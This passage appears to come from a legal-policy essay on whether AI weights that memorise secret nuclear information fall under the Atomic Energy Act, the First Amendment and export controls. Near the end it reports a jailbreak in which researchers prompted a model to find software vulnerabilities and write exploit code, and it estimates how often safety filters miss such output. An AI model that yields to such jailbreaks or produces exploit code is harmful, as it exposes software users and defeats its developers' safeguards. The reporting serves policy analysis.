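Backups would add to the record-keeping. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the weights. If a company saved 100 checkpoints and its storage system kept three copies of each, it would have 300 files to account for. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accountability for Secret Restricted Data* requires logs for electronic matter and covers everything that "has been in his custody at any time", so the company would still need records of files it had deleted. Some checkpoints might predate the model's exposure to the passage,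 but running the extraction test on them would require putting both the passage and the checkpoints on an approved computer.

Fine-tuned copies would probably stay restricted, because further training tends to leave most of a model's knowledge in place. Even attempts at unlearning often only block access to that knowledge. A customer who stored the fine-tuning changes in a separate file could keep that file if the extra training text was harmless, but it would be useless without the original weights.

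A smaller model trained on the first model's answers, a process developers call distillation, never receives the original weights. The expected number of times the secret passage appears in the training answers is the number of answers multiplied by the chance that each one contains it. That chance might be practically zero for answers about cooking, even if there are ten million of them, while a few thousand answers about weapons could include the passage several times. The smaller model's status should therefore depend on what it learned, not on which model produced its training answers. Distillation might be a fairly cheap way for the company to get back to an unrestricted product, though someone with a clearance would have to check the training answers for the passage and paraphrases of it.

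### Whether the public could keep using the model

If the weights are classified matter, it would be very hard to run an ordinary public chatbot under DOE's rules. The weights would have to run on an approved system, but that system would send answers to millions of people without clearances.

A filter would have to be extremely good. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts in its test. If a filter missed the secret passage at the same rate, and a user got the model to produce it 20 times, the chance of at least one copy getting through would be

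1 − 0.948²⁰ ≈ 66 percent,

assuming that the misses were independent. A filter that compared every answer with the passage itself could do better. But it would need to hold the passage, or something derived from it, so the filter might be classified as well.

On Zhang and Henderson's reading, perhaps only the outputs of a well-filtered model are born secret. The company could then continue the service, and its main task would be to keep restricted answers from users. The choice between the two readings matters most for a closed-weight developer, because it could determine whether the company still has a product. Part 1016 provides for waivers, so DOE could soften the effects of the stricter reading, for example by letting the service run while the company trained a replacement without the passage.

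### Copies that people have already downloaded

If the company had published the weights, restricted status would apply to every copy, because the Act has no exception for information that has become public. Zhang and Henderson write that once a model containing restricted data is released, "you can't take it back".

Most people with a copy would probably not be committing a crime, because the Act's main offences require more than possession. A person who had downloaded the model to translate recipes could probably keep it. Someone who uploaded it again after an official warning would be in a much weaker legal position.

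The government could ask a court to order American websites to stop offering the file. This would reduce casual downloads but do little about copies abroad, and a foreign weapons programme could easily have one already. DOE might eventually stop trying to control the file, as it did with the Argonne scientists' letter.

Until DOE declassified the information, the rules would mostly burden people who follow them. A physicist at Los Alamos with the model on an unclassified laptop would have classified matter on an unapproved computer, while a student in another country could keep using the same file. This problem is realistic, since the NNSA's laboratories built their own prototype from public Llama models. Declassification would solve it, but would also lift the restrictions on every other document containing the same information and officially confirm the information was genuine.

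### The signalling problem

An order against a particular model would suggest to readers that some of its nuclear answers are right, which DOE's no-comment policy is meant to avoid. How much they would learn depends on how often DOE restricts models that are wrong. Let r be the chance that a model's answer to some question is right, a the chance that DOE restricts the model if the answer is right, and b the chance that it does so if the answer is wrong. Once DOE has restricted the model, the chance that its answer is right becomes

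ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

Suppose that 10 of 100 open-weight models have the right answer, and that DOE restricts half of those 10 but only 1 percent of the other 90. Picking a restricted model instead of a random one would raise a reader's chance of getting a right answer from 10 percent to about 85 percent.

DOE could remove the signal by restricting half of all models, whether their answers are right or wrong. The chance that a given model has the right answer would then stay at 10 percent, but DOE would have restricted 45 models with wrong answers to hide five with right ones.

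The signal has limits. An order might not reveal which answer caused it, and a model that had memorised one real passage might produce nonsense about everything else, so readers could trust the model too much. The signal would be most useful to someone asking about a narrow subject on which the model always gives the same answer.

If a published model became restricted, DOE would have to choose between keeping that quiet and warning the people who already had copies. DOE requires restricted documents to be sent in two envelopes, and the outer one must not show that the contents are classified. The equivalent for a model would be a private request to the developer to withdraw it without explanation. Companies retire models for many reasons, so this might attract little attention. But people with copies would get no warning, so it would be hard to show that they had reason to believe anything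 was wrong with sharing them.

### Where it would help against theft

Restricted status would be more useful for a closed-weight model that nobody has copied yet. The company would have to screen staff, log access and allow DOE inspections. The biggest gain might come from taking the weights off computers connected to the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to prevent people from extracting sensitive information, including weights, from an AI system connected to the internet.

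RAND's study describes five security levels for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable state spying organisations, which can have more than 1,000 people and spend years on an operation. Such a defence requires more than safes, guards and clearances. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took files from the NSA, which later began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data.

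Secrecy rules also would not stop a rival from training its own model on the answers of a model still in public use. This technique, called distillation, is closer to copying the model's behaviour, which may be all the rival wants, though AI Frontiers describes it as partly reconstructing the weights.

The larger weakness is that the Act would protect only models found to contain nuclear information. It would not protect a model that was exceptionally good at hacking but had learned no restricted data, even if a foreign government badly wanted to steal it. Most developers already have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights.

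### Whether the Act overrides state AI laws

If nuclear information in models is a federal matter, states may have less freedom to pass laws about it. Zhang and Henderson discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have made developers of certain large models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

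They argue that the Act already regulates much of the nuclear part. Because it "does not contain a savings clause", a provision that preserves other laws, they say the federal government may already have exclusive authority. Lawyers call this field pre-emption, which means Congress has taken over a subject so completely that states cannot regulate it, even in ways that fit with federal law.

The Act has several savings clauses, so the claim about the savings clause is wrong. Section 2166 of the U.S. Code provides that the Act's main sections on controlling information "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", and section 2279 uses the same wording for the Act's criminal provisions. Section 274(k) of the Act preserves states' authority to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards.

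But none of these clauses clearly protects a state AI law. Section 274(k) limits only the effect of section 274, whose U.S. Code text covers nuclear materials and radiation, not information. Section 2166 is more relevant, but it also forbids any "Government agency" to use other laws inconsistently with the Act. The Act uses that term for federal agencies, so Congress may have been thinking only of federal laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a savings clause does not protect a state law that conflicts with federal law.

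Courts have also found field pre-emption under this Act despite section 274(k). The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. New York, City of* (1978) summarises a ruling that New York City could not require its own safety certificate for a nuclear reactor. The same reporter's *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* summarises an earlier ruling that Minnesota could not set stricter limits on a plant's radioactive waste than the federal ones.

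Both cases were about radiation safety, and the Supreme Court has kept that field fairly narrow. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), it ruled that the federal government controls nuclear safety but let California halt new nuclear plants for economic reasons. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. *English v. General Electric* (1990) held that a state law falls within the field only if it has a direct and substantial effect on radiation-safety decisions at nuclear facilities. In 2019, the Court also upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining.

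A language model is not a nuclear facility, so the government would have to persuade a court that nuclear secrets are a separate field reserved for federal law. Its best precedent might be *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not prosecute sedition against the United States because Congress had taken over that subject. State laws that restricted who may hold restricted data or forced developers to publish classified test results would probably fail for similar reasons.

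Liability after a disaster looks more like *Silkwood*, so that part of a law like SB 1047 would be more likely to survive. The Act also does not regulate chemical or biological weapons, so a court could strike down a state's nuclear rules and keep its rules on those weapons. As Zhang and Henderson argue, some state provisions are at risk, but the risk is narrower than their argument about the savings clause suggests.

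### Clear federal thresholds

Zhang and Henderson would prefer one federal policy to varying state laws that courts might strike down. Their proposed thresholds come with tests that would cover AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools. The tests would also cover open models, which they consider especially urgent to test.

They do not propose numerical thresholds. DOE could hardly publish a threshold based on restricted questions, but it could use a public measure, such as the amount of computing used in training or a score on an unclassified physics test. Any model above the threshold would go to the NNSA for confidential testing. Such a threshold would be crude, since a small model trained on a leaked report could fall below it and a large one with no nuclear secrets could exceed it.

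Testing before release would greatly reduce the signalling problem. If a developer cancelled a model after the NNSA had tested it, people might guess why, but they would have no copy of it to query. A fixed waiting period for every model above the threshold would also prevent people from inferring anything from a short delay.

Thresholds would do much less about models that are already public. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might focus more on "downstream interventions". They do not give examples, but an obvious one is guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other.

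## Whether the First Amendment would allow it

Even if the Atomic Energy Act covers a weights file, a developer could argue that an order against publishing it violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A judge would have to decide whether the weights are speech and, if so, whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict them. Whether weights are speech was still unclear in October 2026, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). Lawyers therefore argue from cases about encryption, DVD-copying software and newspapers.

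### What *Bernstein* decided about code

The usual starting point is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him permission to share either one under export rules that covered encryption. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour.

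The panel compared source code, the text that programmers write, to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The government replied that a computer can also run the code, but the judges did not think this removed the code's protection. They also objected that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

The panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, so the ruling is narrower than its common summary, "code is speech". The opinion also has no legal force, because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued its own ruling. Meanwhile, the government let Bernstein post his work.

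Two other appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment covers source code, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Lower courts in their regions must follow these rulings. The protection can be limited, however. In *Corley*, the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the information it conveyed to programmers.

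### The argument that weights are not speech

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) argues that weights are much further from speech than Snuffle was. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a toy model, but even a skilled engineer who opened its weights would see only numbers. People normally load those numbers into a computer to make it do something, not to communicate with each other.

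Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because an engineer might learn something by examining them. He draws on the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* soon after the court decided it. Kerr argued that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. Every object conveys information about itself, so if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover every object.

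In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also argue that nobody writes the weights, since training sets them automatically. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expression if someone means to convey a particular message and viewers are likely to understand it. Publishing weights usually meets neither condition.

The Court, however, applies that test to conduct such as flag burning, not to books or paintings. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay Group of Boston* (1995), the justices noted that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, neither of which has a clear message. Applying the test to weights therefore assumes that publishing them is conduct, which is the point in dispute.

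*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree that weights are instructions to a machine and compare them to the object code that the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on. A judge might find this agreement persuasive, but commentary is not binding.

Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, which would make publishing them expressive. A ban on sharing weights might also stop people from using a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would interfere with players' rights even if nobody can read the game's object code. He considers the second problem limited because most people use models that run on a company's servers.

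### The argument that they are

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that people on both sides of the debate tend not to distinguish an AI system's algorithms, which tell the computer what to do, from its weights, which are data the algorithms work on. In a language model, the weights represent an enormous body of human writing.

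People also choose the writing a model is trained on. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". Paradis would treat the selection of training text the same way. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also bases part of its argument for protecting AI on a right to editorial control.

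Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. The judges in *Corley* similarly wrote that a novel encoded entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English. Although that remark was not part of the ruling, it makes unreadability alone a poor reason for denying protection.

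The argument about selection is weaker. The developer of a general-purpose model typically collects as much text as it can, which is also why classification by compilation fits such a model badly. *Moody* concerned posts that people could read, whereas a model usually writes something new. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether the answer might change if a platform let an AI tool make its decisions. Paradis's distinction between data and instructions is also hard to maintain, because the algorithms in a language model can't produce a sensible sentence without the weights.

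Whether the First Amendment protects what models write is also disputed. In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Salib argues that an AI's answer is not its maker's speech, just as a child's words are not the parents' speech. He accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak.

Readers may have rights of their own, though. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. A user could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers without claiming that the chatbot has rights.

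### A conflict between the government's arguments

In a nuclear case, the government would have difficulty arguing both that a weights file falls under the Atomic Energy Act and that it is not speech. Its lawyers would have to persuade a judge that the file contains or reveals information about weapons, but they would also want to describe it as a machine component that conveys no information to anyone.

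Model weights could contain Restricted Data even if distributing them is not speech. Similarly, a metal part might reveal a secret weapon design to anyone who measures it, but shipping the part would not be speech. This position is harder to defend if the model has memorised a page of a leaked report. The government would then be restricting the weights because people could use them to read the page, which looks a lot like restricting the page itself.

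A model that has memorized a passage containing restricted data fits the Act best, but its developer also has the best claim to be distributing speech. It would not matter much that the developer hadn't written the passage, because the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, which they hadn't written either. If a model could only work out the answer by reasoning, the file would contain no sentence for the developer to call speech, but there would also be little reason to call it restricted data.

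### How much the government would have to prove

If weights are not speech, the First Amendment would do little to stop the government from restricting them. If they are, the government's burden depends on why it is restricting them and whether it acts before publication.

| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule targets something other than the message, such as what a program does | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no more restriction of speech than that interest requires |
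| Strict scrutiny | The rule applies because of the subject or message | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Prior-restraint test, in Justice Stewart's version | The government stops speech before publication | Publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" |

Congress defined restricted data by its subject, so an order based on that definition would normally face strict scrutiny. The government would probably try to rely on *Corley* instead and argue that it objected to what the model could do. Either way, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is plainly an important enough interest, so the dispute would be about whether the order was necessary.

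An order against publication has to meet an even higher standard. *Near v. Minnesota* allowed such orders only in exceptional cases, such as to stop the publication of troopship sailing dates. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the majority held in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying such an order. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions.

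Stewart's wording has become the usual test, though only Justice White joined his opinion. The opinion is influential because only four of the nine justices would have ruled for the newspapers without those two. Justice Brennan required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. But he also said, without deciding the point, that even in peacetime there might be grounds to suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust", so either side in a case about model weights could quote him.

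The Court took a somewhat different approach in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), which concerned news coverage before a murder trial. It weighed how serious the harm would be against how unlikely it was. It also asked whether milder measures could prevent the harm and whether the order restricting coverage would work.

The choice between these approaches could decide a nuclear case. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign weapons programme finds a secret passage in a published model, a 20 percent chance that the passage then tells it something new, and a 10 percent chance that the new information lets it finish a weapon it would otherwise have failed to build. The overall chance is

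0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 percent.

The government would lose under Stewart's test, because a 1 percent chance of harm falls far short of "surely". It might have a case under the approach in *Nebraska Press*, because the harm could be enormous.

These tests come from the Supreme Court, but the Court has never decided whether software is speech, so nearly everything said about which test applies to weights is commentary. Judge Warren's injunction against *The Progressive* is the only ruling that applied the Atomic Energy Act to a publisher, and it doesn't bind other courts.

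### An order against publishing weights

A ban on all open-weight models would be the hardest kind to defend. Masnick (2026), a critic of the idea, reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting them in 2026 and that most of the AI industry opposed it. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it needed to suppress models that contain no information about weapons.

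An order against one model is easier to justify, especially if NNSA testers have shown that it can reproduce a leaked passage. A judge who agreed with Rozenshtein would probably uphold the order. The developer could still publish its research and source code, and perhaps offer a filtered version of the model online. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, treats weights, code and training data as components that a developer can open or close separately, so restricting one doesn't require restricting the others.

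If a judge agreed with Paradis, the order would face strict scrutiny and the prior-restraint test. He points out that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The case gives their argument only limited support, because the Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with those groups and left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with any of those groups.

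Irreparable harm would be the easiest point for the government to prove, because a developer can't recall published weights or, as Nobel and colleagues note, patch the copies. A federal appeals court relied heavily on similar reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), when it refused to suspend export controls on computer files for 3D-printed guns. The court reasoned that if Defense Distributed posted the files and later lost its case, they would stay online essentially forever. The majority did not decide whether the company was likely to win its free-speech claim, and one judge dissented.

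The government might win a temporary order blocking a model's release long before any court decided whether weights are speech. That order could matter more to a fast-moving company than the final ruling, because a model held back for a year may not be worth releasing.

Direct and immediate harm would be much harder to show. Someone would have to download the model, ask the right question and recognise the right answer, and a weapons programme would still need years of industrial work. Under *Nebraska Press*, a developer could also argue that the order would be pointless if the same passage was on the web or other people already had copies of the weights.

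A narrow order would also be difficult to write, because nobody can black out one passage in a weights file. An order would stop people from downloading the whole model, including its ability to answer questions on unrelated subjects such as cooking and French grammar. A judge might reduce this effect by letting the developer publish a version retrained without the passage, but retraining would be cheap only for a small model and very expensive for a large one.

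### An order to guard a closed model

If the government ordered a company to keep its weights on approved computers, screen its staff and log every copy, that order would be the easiest of the three to defend. The company wants to keep the weights secret anyway, so the government would not be silencing a willing speaker.

Companies that deal in speech must still obey ordinary rules about how they run their premises. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. A rule requiring locks and access logs for model weights has a similarly weak connection to expression, though the Court has never considered such a rule.

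The order would raise more serious questions if it affected more than the file. If the company could not meet the security rules while running a public chatbot, millions of people would lose a source of information. Those people could then rely on *Lamont*, and even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that regulating AI outputs can affect listeners' rights.

In June 2026 an Anthropic customer, a legal-software company with Canadian developers, sued over lost access to two models, challenging the export order that had led Anthropic to disable them worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls about a week later (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on them.

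Employees might object if the order stopped them from discussing their work. The government would have a strong case if the employees had signed secrecy agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that his book contained nothing classified. AI staff who had never signed such an agreement or received government secrets would have a better claim.

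If the government made the company destroy the file or hand it over, the company's best objection may be that the government had taken its property, rather than that it had restricted speech. Mark and Scher expect a related problem with due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and think the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model.

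### An order against a research paper

A paper on training methods would get the strongest protection because it consists of sentences, equations and perhaps some source code, all written for other people to read. In *Bernstein*, the trial court held that the government could not require a licence for the academic paper. Rozenshtein excludes academic research and readable code from his argument against protecting weights, so he and Paradis would probably agree on this ranking.

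Mark and Scher think that training algorithms are likely to be protected and that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. They doubt the government could meet Stewart's test, because the disasters people fear from advanced AI have not happened, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons had already been demonstrated. A new demonstration of serious harm would strengthen the government's case, but the government would still have to connect the harm to a particular paper.

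The Atomic Energy Act would not help the government either, because a general method for training language models is not data about nuclear weapons or materials, even if somebody later uses it to train a model that can provide information about both. Justice White thought in 1971 that clear authority from Congress might make a difference, but the government would not have that authority here unless Congress passed a new law.

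A paper would be a harder case if it printed a restricted passage as evidence that a model had memorised it. The government could ask the researchers to remove the passage, and readers could still learn how the extraction method works. A court would be much more likely to uphold an order limited to that passage than one against the whole paper.

A paper might also give detailed instructions for restoring nuclear knowledge that a developer had removed from a published model. Paradis notes that appeals courts have let the government punish people for spreading instructions on making illegal drugs, evading tax and arranging a murder. Most of those cases involved punishment after publication, so they are weaker authority for an order blocking publication. They would also apply less well to a paper written to warn developers that their safeguards fail.

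The same problem could arise with documents that set out an AI model's values and how it should behave. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment issues. Like a research paper, such a document is readable text written by people, regardless of how a court treats the weights trained using it.

### Licensing before release

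The government could require developers to get permission before releasing models, instead of suing over individual ones. Vagle argues that any such system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because, without them, a court that later decided weights were speech might throw out the whole system.

The Supreme Court set out those protections in cases about film censors and parade permits. Officials need clear standards and must decide quickly. Applicants need a prompt hearing before a judge, where the government has to justify a refusal. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about allegedly obscene pictures seized by customs officers, the Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and allowed 60 days for a decision.

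DOE's review process for potential restricted data would have trouble meeting these standards if the department imposed it on AI developers. Outsiders can't consult the classification guides, a new determination can take 90 days, and DOE hears the final appeal itself. An injunction under section 2280 comes closer to meeting them, because the Attorney General has to persuade a judge first.

The administration's voluntary framework for testing models before release would also be hard to defend if it became a compulsory licence, because the framework is unpublished and a developer can't check its model against standards it has never seen. Conner lists who has access to the document as an open question.

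A licensing rule that did not depend on a model's content would need fewer safeguards, judging by *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Court upheld a permit rule for large events in city parks. A 30-day wait for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation might be such a rule. But if DOE refused to license a model because of its output about nuclear weapons, the refusal would depend on content, and the developer could demand the full set of safeguards.

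## Other legal routes to keeping weights secret

The Atomic Energy Act protects only nuclear information, but a model can be dangerous without containing any. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline because it was worried about hacking. The table compares the Act with export controls and two other laws that officials might use to keep weights secret.

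| Law | What triggers it | Does it reach private work? | Does it bind people inside the country? | Has the government used it on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Information that fits the definition of restricted data | Yes, though DOE's rules require a signature from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Yes | The NNSA has tested models, but DOE has announced no decision about weights |
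| Executive Order 13526 | An authorised official's decision | Only if the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government | Mainly people who have agreed to protect government secrets | Yes, for models that handle classified documents; no known decision about a commercial model's weights |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that an agency considers harmful to publish | Yes | Yes | No known order about weights |
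| Export controls | Sending controlled technology or software abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national | Yes | Only in dealings with foreign nationals | Yes, in June 2026 |

### Ordinary classification

Under Executive Order 13526, which governs national security information, an official can classify information only if it concerns one of eight subjects and the official can describe the damage a leak would do. The subjects are broad enough to cover many AI models, since they include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The main obstacle to classifying a private company's weights is that the order covers only information that the government owns, controls, or produced, or that others produced for it.

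A government contract can make a company's model weights eligible for classification. If the Defense Department pays a company to train a model that plans air defences, the company produces those weights for the government, so an official could classify them even if all the training text was public. Buying access to a chatbot that the company already sells doesn't make the chatbot's weights eligible, because the company made them for its customers in general.

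The department might instead pay the company to fine-tune its chatbot. The department could then classify the fine-tuned weights, or just the difference between them and the original, but the original would still belong to the company. If the company fine-tuned the model on classified documents, nobody would need to make a new classification decision. The order's rules on derivative classification cover "generating in new form" information that is already classified, which fairly describes training if the weights retain some of the documents' content. The Pentagon's plans to let companies train models on classified data would therefore probably produce classified weights.

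Testing a company's model gives officials much less power over its weights. They can classify their own questions, notes and scores. But the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and an agency that borrows a copy of the weights did not originate them. The company could give the agency more authority in a testing agreement.

If testers found a prompt that made a commercial model explain how to blind a military radar, officials could classify that finding and share it with a few cleared employees at the company. The order would not let officials stop the company from selling the model. The cleared employees might think the company should withdraw it but be unable to tell their colleagues why.

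Unlike restricted data status, classification under the order normally ends on a set date, often after ten years. This difference may not matter much for weights, because few people will want to steal a model that is ten years old.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to DOE and the defence agencies, and if one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office can keep renewing it. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully violates an order faces up to two years in prison. The applicant can ask the government for compensation.

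This law is a weak way to keep weights secret because it depends on someone applying for a patent. A developer that wants secrecy has little reason to apply, since a patent normally requires it to explain the invention to the public, and one that wants to publish its weights can do so without a patent application.

A patent application would also be more likely to describe a training method than to list 70 billion weights. A secrecy order on the method might still affect the weights, because the law forbids disclosing material information about the invention. The government could argue that an expert could work out the method from the weights, but it would have to show that this was realistic.

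### Export controls on a weights file

The Commerce Department's export rules cover technology and software as well as physical goods. They also treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay about the June case, accepts that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release.

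If Commerce controlled a particular weights file, a company would need a licence to send it to Dublin or give it to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. It could still give the file to an American engineer in the same office without a licence, an exception the Atomic Energy Act does not make.

The export rules also exempt software that has already been published, so they are of little use once a file is public. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used this exemption, but it fits an open-weight model much better, since Anthropic never published the weights of the models in question.

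For a few months in 2025, it looked as if Commerce would control some weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published that January, created a category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with N weights trained on D tokens needs roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-sixteenth of the threshold. The rule would have covered only very large models, regardless of the information in their weights, so it would not have covered a smaller model that had memorised a page of a secret report.

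The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which nobody had ever enforced, so officials had no ready-made category for weights when they became worried about Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule mainly about computer chips, formally ended the earlier rule in November 2026.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

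Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable, the version with strong safeguards, was for the public, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

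Lutnick cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. It later found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also tested competitors' models, so others could check the results. The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).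 An official also told Axios that the administration had tried to stop the release beforehand, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

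By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Whether using a model is an export

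Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce can send one without first writing a public rule. He cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although his order covered every foreign national.

The harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users received its answers but never its weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce explained in 2016 that merely being able to access a technology does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly finds that controlling software is not new, but that applying rules written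 for separate transfers to a service anyone can use at any time is.

Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed export rules exclude object code.

That exclusion could also cause trouble for the government in a case about weights. Lawyers who argue that the First Amendment doesn't cover weights compare them to object code. If a court accepted that comparison under the export rules too, giving a weights file to a foreign engineer in the United States might not be a deemed export. The government would then have to argue that weights are like object code under the First Amendment but not under the export rules. It could do so, since the laws define their terms differently, but an opponent would point out the inconsistency.

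Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He also raised the possibility that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for making an export-controlled item. This resembles Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that a filtered model's outputs might be born secret while its weights are not. Rozenshtein's theory would suit a nuclear case fairly well because officials could point to particular answers, though Lutnick's order named only the models.

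Sanctions law might not have worked better. The president can use it to block many dealings with foreigners, but Congress exempted "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify. No court settled these questions before the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

### Whether it amounted to licensing

President Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 ten days before the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration then created a licensing system anyway, and that the system was bad because the administration acted after the model's release and had no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also criticises the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies.

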